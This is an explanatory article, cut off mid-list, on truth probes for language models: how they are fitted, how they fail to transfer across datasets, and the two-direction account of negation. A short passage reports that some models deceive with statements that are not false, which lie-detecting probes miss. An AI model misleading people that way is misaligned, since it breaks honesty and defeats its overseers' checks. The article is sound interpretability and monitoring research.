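# Training Truth Probes on Diverse Data: Many Datasets, Negated Statements and Generalization

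## Truth probes and the failure of a single training dataset

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a large language model's internal activations whether a text is true or false. Language models often write false sentences in a fluent and confident tone, and a working probe would let software flag them without looking anything up. Early probes did fairly well on texts that resembled their training data but often failed on others. Much of the work since 2023 has tried to fix this with more varied training data, for instance by adding negated sentences or pooling dozens of datasets.

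### How a truth probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

To build a probe, a researcher first collects statements that are indisputably true or false. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) used sentences such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "Indium has the symbol As" (false). The model reads each statement separately, and the researcher saves one activation from each, normally at the last token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that information in these models flows only forward. In "The earth is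 round", the activation at "round" can therefore draw on the whole sentence, while the activation at "The" can contain nothing about "round".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found some experimental support for this choice. They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and measured whether the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying the activations at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation had a strong effect, which suggests that the model stores information about the whole statement there. For the layer, Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the spread within each group.

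The researcher then fits a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Write $h_i$ for the activation of statement $i$, after subtracting the average of all training activations, and $y_i$ for its label, 1 if true and 0 if false. The mass-mean probe takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

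$$\theta_{mm} = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two true statements gave (2, 1) and (4, −1) while two false ones gave (−2, 1) and (−4, −1). The averages are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the direction is their difference, (6, 0). The probe scores a new activation by multiplying it by the direction entry by entry and adding the results, so (1, 5) scores 6 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 6. The score is positive, so the probe outputs "true". The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

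A logistic regression probe instead searches for the direction with the smallest classification loss:

$$\theta_{lr} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log \sigma(\theta^T h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\theta^T h_i)\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the statement is true. The loss increases as the probe gives true statements lower probabilities or false statements higher ones.

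Logistic regression and mass-mean probing can find different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which separates the training examples better. The mass-mean direction does not tilt. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark add the tilt back by scoring with $\theta_{mm}^T \Sigma^{-1} h$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the true and false groups. They leave out $\Sigma^{-1}$ on other datasets.

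Both probes need a threshold, which is usually zero when the activations are centred. The points that score zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to the probe's direction. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this boundary the truthfulness hyperplane. Some probes are small neural networks with curved boundaries, but the extra flexibility may not help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that the linear ones trained to minimise a loss outperformed the neural network.

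Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three false ones 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. But the true statement scores higher in all nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the 0.7 dropped to 0.58, that true statement would score below the false one at 0.6, and the AUROC would fall to 8/9, or 0.89, while accuracy stayed the same. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and one well below 0.5 means the probe's scores track a real pattern in the wrong direction.

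### Three things a probe may detect

Researchers use "truth probe" and "lie detector" loosely, and the training labels determine which of several things a probe can learn to detect. Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of declarative statements that someone else wrote and the model reads. They exclude text such as "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in? Paris is in Egypt", where the final statement is false but follows the instruction.

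A probe may instead predict whether the model's own answer is correct. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this before the model has written anything, by averaging the outputs of probes at many layers. The model may answer wrongly simply because it doesn't know the answer, and a probe could do well by detecting how hard the question is.

A model lies only if it has the right information and outputs something else. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each training example for a lie probe consists of a user's query and the model's reply, labeled by whether the reply is a lie. Such labels are hard to get right. *Did You Lie* sought test models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they state, and judges that most existing models trained for this purpose do not meet that standard. Models can also deceive without lying. *Probing the Limits of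 the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) finds that some models reliably mislead with statements that are not false, and a probe that looks for falsehood would miss this deception.

In ordinary honest text, the correct answer and the answer the model gives are the same, so a probe fitted only on such text could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training on both deceptive and compliant contexts wherever labelled examples of deception exist.

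### Three tests of a probe

A probe's measured performance depends heavily on the test data. The easiest test uses new examples from the training dataset. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%. A harder test uses a new dataset for a familiar task, such as a second set of trivia questions after training on a first. The hardest uses an unfamiliar task, such as summaries after training on multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues call these in-domain, cross-domain and cross-task tests, and give the last the most weight.

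A truth probe trained on a single dataset can score much lower on others. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe, trained only on TruthfulQA (a set of questions that measures how truthfully models answer), fell from 82% accuracy on that dataset to 54% on others. The same happens in newer and larger models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 0.95 within their own dataset, but one trained on a particular kind of lying reached an AUROC of only about 0.28 on other kinds of truth.

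Chance is sometimes the wrong baseline for these accuracies. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements alone, without using a language model. When trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.00. This is expected, because the test set contains the same pairs of numbers with their labels swapped. On the same test, a probe on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B had an accuracy of 0.07, and one on the 70B model had 0.55. An accuracy far below 0.5 can therefore come from surface wording, and an accuracy near 0.5 can already be an improvement over the wording classifier.

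### The early history, 2023

Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) prompted much of this research. They reasoned that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict the next words well. For example, a correction is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth", while the text after "The Earth orbits the sun" may move on to other planets.

Azaria and Mitchell found no suitable data, so they put together 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they filled in sentences with values from tables and made false versions by using a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and the 48 that either person questioned were removed. Azaria and Mitchell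 then trained a neural network classifier, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on topic-specific regularities.

On OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, the probe averaged 71% accuracy at the best layer, ranging from 81% on cities to 61% on animals. On LLaMA2-7b, it averaged 83% at the best layer. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it to judge the statements gave about 54%, close to chance. Azaria and Mitchell also checked for memorisation by shuffling the labels. Accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, so the probe was using a real regularity, but this could have been any property that accompanied truth in those sentences.

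Azaria and Mitchell then ran the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself. The layer 28 classifier had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64% because it called about 70% of the sentences true, while human judges called 49% true. When they used 30% of the sentences to pick a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

The training data varied mainly in topic. As Bürger and colleagues point out, Azaria and Mitchell trained on affirmative statements, which assert something without a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and added a seventh affirmative dataset on capitals. They kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, which if anything inflates the results. The probes again did well on held-out topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements from two of the datasets, so that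 "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true.

| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | .810 | .821 | .826 |
| Negated facts | none | .373 | .373 | .408 |
| Negated facts | negated companies | .601 | .568 | .526 |
| Companies | none | .742 | .766 | .722 |
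| Negated companies | none | .431 | .460 | .555 |
| Negated companies | negated facts | .596 | .629 | .567 |

When the probes were trained only on affirmative statements, five of the six accuracies on negated statements were below 50%. Negation is a mild change compared with the tests above, since the subject matter and the task stay the same and only one word is new. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get roughly 18% on the negated facts, since it gets 82% on the originals. A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation", one of the possibilities Levinstein and Herrmann list, would call every negated statement false and get about 50%. The observed accuracies of 37% to 41% lie between these two figures. Bürger and colleagues later traced the failure to a component of the fitted direction that reverses under negation.

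Adding one set of negated statements to the training data helped, but the probes still reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. They had already seen the affirmative version of every test statement and, when the test was on facts, 550 negated sentences on the other subject. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not far beyond them.

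That conclusion is based on one model, three late layers and two negated datasets, and later work has qualified it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities labels the negated ones backwards in early layers but classifies them well from the middle layers on.

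Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated and compound sentences would give better probes, but they worried more about the labels. Supervised training needs statements that people can label with confidence, and across any such collection truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. They compare this to training a classifier to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Adding photographs of cows on sand would remove that shortcut, but there may be others that nobody has thought of. More varied data likewise rules out rival properties one at a time, but a probe that fits more datasets may still be tracking something other than truth.

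## Which single training sets transfer best

If varied training data helps by ruling out rival properties, a single dataset that rules out several should transfer better than one that rules out few. Marks and Tegmark tested this on short factual statements, and Misha Wagner tested it in 2024 on a wider mix of statements and questions. Their rankings of the training sets don't fully agree.

### Transfer between simple statements

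Marks and Tegmark built most of their statements from templates so that little besides truth would vary within a dataset. Their city dataset has one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually deleted translations with ambiguous words. The comparisons use 45 number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine, which gives 1,980 ordered pairs (45 × 44). The last three datasets in the table come from other researchers and are messier.

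| Dataset | Example or template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine (true) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country] | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | 354 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four (true) | 1,980 |
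| Smaller than | x is smaller than y | 1,980 |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2] | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that [statement 1] or that [statement 2] | 1,500 |
| Companies | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg (true) | 1,200 |
| Common claims | Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable (true) | 4,450 |
| Counterfact | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish (true) | 31,960 |

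They trained probes on only a few of these: cities, cities with their negations, "larger than", and "larger than" with "smaller than". A fifth training set, "likely", served as a control. It contains text that is neither true nor false, labeled by whether the last token is the model's most likely or 100th most likely prediction. A probe trained on it can learn how probable a text is but has no examples of truth. They tested every probe on all 11 true/false datasets, using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

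The probes were fitted with logistic regression, mass-mean probing and, for the two paired training sets, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two activations in each pair are far apart.

Probes trained on either of the two paired sets had higher average accuracy on other datasets than probes trained on cities or "larger than" alone, and probes trained on the likely dataset did badly. The ranking varied by model and method. On the 70B model, the mass-mean probe trained on cities and their negations did poorly, but the one trained on both kinds of comparison did well. Marks and Tegmark list this among the results they can't explain.

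The most striking transfer was from number comparisons to Spanish-English translations, because the two datasets share almost no words and judging a translation has little to do with comparing numbers. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained only on number comparisons classified at least 92% of the translations correctly on LLaMA-13B. In the published version, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons exceeded 95% with all three methods on the 13B and 70B LLaMA-2 models.

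High accuracy on the translations does not by itself show that a probe tracks truth, because truth and the probability the 70B model gives the text have a correlation of 0.95 on these statements. Even the likely probe does well on them. The number comparisons are better evidence because probability does not reliably indicate truth there. LLaMA-13B gives the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". A probe trained on such sentences could not have succeeded by learning probability. On the negated datasets, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, the likely probe did worse than chance.

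Transfer also improved with model size. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features, which may separate true from false statements in one dataset but not in others, while larger models also represent more abstract concepts. If so, the choice of training set matters most for small models.

### Why opposite statements might help

Marks and Tegmark found that the direction from false to true in LLaMA-13B differed between some datasets. The directions for cities and negated cities were roughly at right angles, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" were roughly opposite. They considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only other features that correlate with truth in some datasets. It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have a single truth direction, along with other features that correlate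 with truth in some datasets and with falsehood in others. They favour the last explanation, which they call "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

Their example uses two-dimensional activations, with truth along (1, 1) and a second feature along (−1, 1), which might be something like a close association between a city and a country. True affirmative statements have more of the second feature than false ones, so the difference between the average true and average false activation is (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). True negated statements have less of it than false ones, so the difference is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The two differences are at right angles, so a mass-mean probe trained on the affirmative statements can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Pooling the two datasets in equal numbers cancels the second feature, and the average difference is (1, 1), the truth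 direction.

The same arithmetic applies to the number comparisons. If the second feature is three times as strong, the differences become (−2, 4) and (4, −2). These point in nearly opposite directions, so a probe trained on one dataset reverses true and false on the other. The average of the two differences is still (1, 1). Bürger and colleagues later explained negation similarly, using two directions.

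Several observations fit this explanation. If the model had no truth direction, some other feature would have to correlate with truth in every dataset and also influence the model's outputs, which Marks and Tegmark consider implausible. They also found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for cities and negated cities start out opposite, become orthogonal in later layers, and finally align. This may be because the model first computes something like association and later a more general notion of truth.

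Training on opposites helps less broadly than the averages suggest. For cities, Marks and Tegmark attribute most of the gain to better accuracy on negated translations, so training on sentences with "not" mostly helped with other sentences containing "not". One of them added in a comment on Wagner's study that, on the 13B model, the pairing usually made transfer to affirmative datasets slightly worse. A probe trained on cities alone did better on the Spanish translations than one trained on cities and their negations. The gain from adding "smaller than" to "larger than" is more impressive, since neither resembles the other test sets.

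Marks and Tegmark also ranked the training sets by how much the probe's direction affects the model's output. They showed the model a few translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true. A score of 0 means the output didn't change. A score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones. The scores below are for mass-mean probes, which beat the other methods in seven of eight conditions.

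| Training set | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| Larger than | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

Adding negations raised all four scores for cities. Adding "smaller than" statements sharply cut the scores for number comparisons on the 13B model, even though the probe trained on both comparisons classified these translations more accurately than the probe trained on "larger than" alone. On the 13B model, the likely direction also had more effect than the direction trained on both comparisons, though it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because probability and truth are strongly linked in the translations. Whatever the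 explanation, the training set that gives the most accurate probe doesn't necessarily give the direction the model uses.

### Wagner's comparison of 18 datasets

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on only two subjects, cities and numbers. Misha Wagner's *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) trained them on 18 datasets, one at a time, using Llama-2-13b-chat. Wagner trained each probe on 400 questions and tested it on up to 2,000 others.

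The datasets came from three earlier papers, each with its own format. Eight are two-choice questions, such as whether a product review is positive or negative, with one choice filled in at the end. Five are multiple-choice exam and common-sense questions, each followed by an answer and the words "The probability of the answer being plausible is". The other five are Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. For three of these (cities, translations and number comparisons), Wagner combined the statements with their opposites.

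Wagner compared eight ways of fitting a linear probe. Four use the truth labels: mass-mean, mass-mean with the covariance correction, logistic regression, and logistic regression after subtracting the average activation of all answers to the same question. The other four don't use labels: CCS, two versions of principal component analysis (which finds the direction along which activations vary most), and the same analysis applied to differences between random pairs of activations. Fitting each of the eight on 18 datasets at ten layers gives 1,440 probes.

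Raw accuracies are hard to compare across datasets, since some questions are harder for the model than others. Wagner therefore reports recovered accuracy, which compares a transferred probe with the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. For a dataset D:

$$\text{recovered accuracy} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{accuracy of the transferred probe on } D}{\text{accuracy of the best probe trained on } D}\right)$$

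To find the denominator, Wagner trained probes on D with every method at every layer, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy, and measured its accuracy on separate test questions. If that probe gets 90% and a probe trained on another dataset gets 72% on D, the second probe has recovered 72/90 = 80% of the accuracy. Wagner caps this figure at 100%, so a probe that gets 95% counts as recovering 100%.

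Weak probes can score high on this measure when the dataset is hard. A coin flip gets 50% accuracy, which is 56% recovered accuracy if the best direct probe gets 90%, but 83% if the best direct probe gets only 60%. When a reader raised a similar worry in the comments, Wagner replied that a random probe would probably compare badly with the best probe on each dataset, and that the reference accuracies had looked sensible. The study does not list them. A recovered accuracy above 80% may therefore mean a good probe on one dataset and a mediocre one on another.

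The accuracies in the formula also come from an easier test than ordinary classification. For most datasets, Wagner counted a probe as right if it scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. This comparison needs no threshold, whereas someone using the probe on a single text would have to choose one. Marks and Tegmark had found that many of their training sets did not yield a threshold that worked well on other data.

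Probes on the earliest layers did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of all probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on average. The best one, a mass-mean probe at layer 21, recovered 92.8%. It was trained on DBpedia, a dataset about sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic. Changing only its method, layer or training set made little difference. Wagner chose this probe using validation questions from the same 18 datasets, so the figure does not show how well it would do on a new dataset.

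The fitting method mattered little, though methods that use labels did somewhat better. The covariance correction did clearly worse than the rest because it helps on the training dataset but hurts on others.

The two-choice questions were the best group to train on, and probes trained on other datasets also did best on them. The simple statements were the worst group to train on, although they have the cleanest labels. Probes trained on other datasets did worst on the multiple-choice questions. Wagner suspects that probes trained on the other two groups depend on the position of the token that settles whether the text is true. In the multiple-choice format, a sentence about plausibility follows that token, and the probe reads the end of that sentence.

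The ranking of the groups partly reflects how many datasets of each format Wagner included. When Wagner grouped the datasets by how well they transfer to one another, the clusters matched the three source papers. For a probe trained on a two-choice dataset, seven of the other 17 datasets share its format, compared with four for a probe trained on simple statements or multiple-choice questions. An average over all datasets therefore gives an advantage to the two-choice questions even if every format transfers equally badly to the others.

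### The conjunction dataset

Averaged over methods and layers, the best single training set in Wagner's study was the one made of conjunctions of two claims about cities, one of the five simple statement sets. It beat the other four by a wide margin, and probes trained on other datasets also transferred to it much more easily than to those four. Wagner first suspected that a low reference accuracy made transfer to it easy, but its reference accuracy was 99.3%.

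In the comments, a *Geometry of Truth* co-author called the result surprising and offered a tentative explanation. On LLaMA-2-13B, probes seemed to transfer better among factual-recall datasets, such as cities and translations, than between those datasets and number comparisons. Probes trained on plain city statements may have learned "correct factual recall", and training on conjunctions may narrow this to truth.

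The way Marks and Tegmark built the conjunctions gives this idea some support. They made each half true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%) so that the whole is true half the time. About 83% of the false conjunctions then contain one true half. A probe that checked only whether the last city is in the last country would get about 79% right, far below the 99.3% that a linear probe can reach. To do well on the training data, a probe therefore needs a feature that depends on both halves.

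The disjunctions undermine this explanation. Marks and Tegmark built them in the mirror-image way, and a probe that checked only the last city would again get about 79%. By this explanation, they should help as much as the conjunctions, but in Wagner's study they did not. The same author wrote that the disjunctions had never transferred well in experiments and that the reason was unknown. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found a similar gap on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements transferred to both conjunctions and disjunctions, but noticeably better to conjunctions on three topics: animal classes, element symbols and Spanish translations. The paper suggests that the model itself is worse at judging whether a disjunction is true. If so, its activations for disjunctions would carry a weaker truth signal, which would make them poor training data too, but nobody in the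 discussion tested this.

### What the good training sets have in common

Including opposites in the training set has the clearest rationale, but the results are mixed. It raised average accuracy in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, though for cities the gain was mostly on other negated statements. In Wagner's study, the three simple sets that contained opposites did much worse than the conjunctions, which contained none. A *Geometry of Truth* author guessed in the comments that the opposites held those sets back, given how opposites had affected transfer on the 13B model. Wagner's two-choice questions contain a different kind of opposite. The same passage appears with the right answer and with the wrong one, so its subject and style can't reveal the label. This pairing may be part of why the questions did well, but Wagner did not test them without it.

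Clear labels seem to matter less than one might expect. The simple statements have the least disputable labels of Wagner's datasets, but as a group they were the worst to train on. Marks and Tegmark did not train on their messier datasets, so we can't tell from their results how much clear labels matter. Clear labels do make a failure easier to interpret, since a low score on "The city of Baghdad is in China" is unlikely to come from a wrong label.

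There is suggestive evidence that training sets with more varied topics and forms transfer better. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared training sets of city locations, medical indications and word definitions, using a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. Word definitions transferred better, which the paper attributes to their range of topics, and city locations transferred worse. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and transfer could still be good between unlike subjects. Probes trained on medical indications reached an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.818 on city locations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Marks and Tegmark's comparisons are a counterexample to the need for variety, since training on two templates and 45 number words was enough for over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations. The conjunctions, which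 use a single template and a single subject, are another.

None of these studies changed one property of a training set while holding the others fixed, so they can't separate the effects of variety, format and the model's own knowledge. The safest way to choose a single dataset is probably to match the format of the texts the probe will be used on, because Wagner's datasets clustered by format.

### Rankings on newer models

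Marks and Tegmark's rankings and Wagner's come from LLaMA and Llama-2 models released in 2023. These rankings may not hold for current models, particularly since transfer improved with model size even within that family. *The Trilemma of Truth* is one of the few later papers to rank single training sets, and like Wagner, it finds that plain city statements are a weak choice.

Work on newer models suggests that the choice among factual datasets matters less for them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth transfer well to the other four. The layer can matter as much as the dataset. Probes trained on the affirmative statements that Poulis and colleagues used failed on negated statements in early layers but not in later ones, so training sets could rank differently at different layers.

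Most probes trained on a single dataset still fail when the task changes more. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate linear probe on each of its datasets and found that they generally fail on new tasks, with some exceptions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. The one trained on simple factual statements in the style of Marks and Tegmark can perform poorly in chat settings because its training data lacked the formatting that marks conversation turns.

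## Training on affirmative and negated statements together

Marks and Tegmark's probes usually transferred better after training on statements and their opposites, but the gains were uneven. Bürger and colleagues gave a more exact account for negated sentences, one kind of opposite. They proposed an equation for how truth and negation combine in an activation. It shows when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail on negated ones, and why training on equal numbers of both fixes this.

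### An equation with two truth directions

The training data started as six sets of affirmative statements. Two came from Marks and Tegmark, one on cities, which is by far the largest, and one on Spanish translations. The others cover element symbols (186 statements), animal classes (164), inventors' home countries (406) and various scientific facts (561). Inserting "not" into the statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann did, produced a negated version of each set, making twelve datasets.

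Every statement has a truth label $\tau$, which is +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. It also has a polarity $p$, which is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. For statement $j$ in dataset $i$, the equation approximates the activation as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P$$

The first term, $\mu_i$, is the average activation of dataset $i$. It absorbs whatever its statements have in common, such as topic and sentence form. The general truth direction $t_G$ enters with a plus sign for every true statement and a minus sign for every false one. The sign of the polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ depends on the product $\tau p$, so it points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. After subtracting $\mu_i$, four kinds of activation remain:

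| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | $t_G + t_P$ | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Negated | $t_G - t_P$ | $-t_G + t_P$ |

Bürger and colleagues choose the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimise the summed squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. They take the same number of statements from each dataset so that larger datasets, such as the one about cities, don't influence the fit more than smaller ones, such as the one about animals.

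With balanced data the solution reduces to averages. Let $d_A$ be half the difference between the average true and average false affirmative activation, and $d_N$ the same for negated statements. The table gives $d_A = t_G + t_P$ and $d_N = t_G - t_P$, so

$$t_G = \frac{d_A + d_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{d_A - d_N}{2}$$

### Why affirmative training fails on negated statements

If each dataset has as many true statements as false ones, the dataset averages cancel, and a mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $2(t_G + t_P)$. The factor of 2 doesn't change the direction. A negated statement has the activation $\tau(t_G - t_P)$ once its dataset average is gone, so, leaving out the factor of 2, the probe scores it

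$$(t_G + t_P)^T\, \tau\,(t_G - t_P) = \tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right)$$

The cross terms cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are at right angles. Everything depends on which direction is longer. The three possible outcomes look like this with activations of two numbers:

| $t_G$ | $t_P$ | Probe direction $t_G + t_P$ | True negated statement $t_G - t_P$ | Score | Outcome on negated statements |
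|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | Correct |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | No separation |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | Reversed |

A false negated statement gets the opposite score in each row. On true affirmative statements the three probes score 5, 2 and 5, so the first and third look equally good on their own training data, and testing on more affirmative statements would not distinguish them.

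Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the reversed case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles). If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, that cosine implies that $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$. The general direction, computed from both kinds of statement, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

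Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes $t_P$ from the probe direction. The true statements average to $\frac{1}{2}[(t_G + t_P) + (t_G - t_P)] = t_G$, and the false ones average to $-t_G$. The probe direction in the third row of the table is therefore (1, 0), up to its length. A true affirmative statement at (1, 2) and a true negated one at (1, −2) both score 1. Marks and Tegmark's two-dimensional example works the same way, with their second feature in place of $t_P$.

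The proportion of affirmative to negated statements also matters. If a share $q$ of the training statements is affirmative, the mass-mean direction is $t_G + (2q - 1)\,t_P$. With three affirmative statements for every negated one, the direction in the third row is (1, 1), and a true negated statement scores 1 − 2 = −1, which still has the wrong sign. The score becomes positive only when the affirmative share falls below 62.5%. This may partly explain why Levinstein and Herrmann gained so little from adding one negated dataset to a mostly affirmative training set, though their probe was a neural network and this arithmetic covers only mass-mean probes.

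### Evidence that two directions are enough

Bürger and colleagues counted the directions that carry truth at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. They subtracted each dataset's average activation, then averaged the centered activations separately over true and false statements. This removes differences in topic and wording, along with variation unrelated to truth. They then ran principal component analysis on the resulting vectors, two per dataset.

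With the six affirmative datasets alone, the first principal component explained about 60% of the variance and the others far less. With the negated datasets included, the first two components together explained more than 60%. These two nearly matched the fitted directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the first and $t_G$ and 0.97 between the second and $t_P$. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations of the statements produced no significant third component.

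This is decent evidence that there are two main directions, but weaker evidence that there are only two, because up to 40% of the truth-related variance lies outside them. The analysis also uses few data points, because after centring, the average true and average false vectors of a balanced dataset are negatives of each other, so the six affirmative datasets contribute only six distinct directions. Restricting the analysis to truth-related variance also matters a lot, since the two components explain only about 10% of the variance in the unprocessed activations.

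In a second experiment, Bürger and colleagues removed the plane spanned by $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and trained again. The new direction still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so it reflects a dataset-specific feature. Balancing the topics in training helps keep such features out of $t_G$. When they added conjunctions to the training data, still with the plane removed, the resulting direction transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. Some general truth information therefore lies outside the plane, but it adds little in practice. With the plane left in place, adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training data barely improved the separation of those statements.

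One topic was held out at a time, in both its affirmative and negated versions. As the equation predicts, the AUROC on the held-out topic was close to 1 along $t_G$ for both polarities, while along $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

Some statements have no polarity in this sense. True and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, even though the two forms are opposites. Bürger and colleagues therefore describe the plane by $t_G$ and $t_P$. Using one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones would require first classifying each statement as affirmative or negated.

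### The TTPD classifier

Affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along $t_G$. Suppose true and false affirmative statements score 3 and 1 along $t_G$, while true and false negated ones score −1 and −3. Within each kind, true statements score higher than false ones, but a threshold of zero labels every affirmative statement true and every negated one false. If affirmative statements score 1 and negated ones −1 along a second direction, subtracting twice the second score from the first gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one.

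Bürger and colleagues built this correction into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It has four steps:

1. Fit $t_G$ by least squares on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Fit a polarity direction with logistic regression, using the labels "affirmative" and "negated". This direction separates the two kinds of sentence and is not $t_P$.
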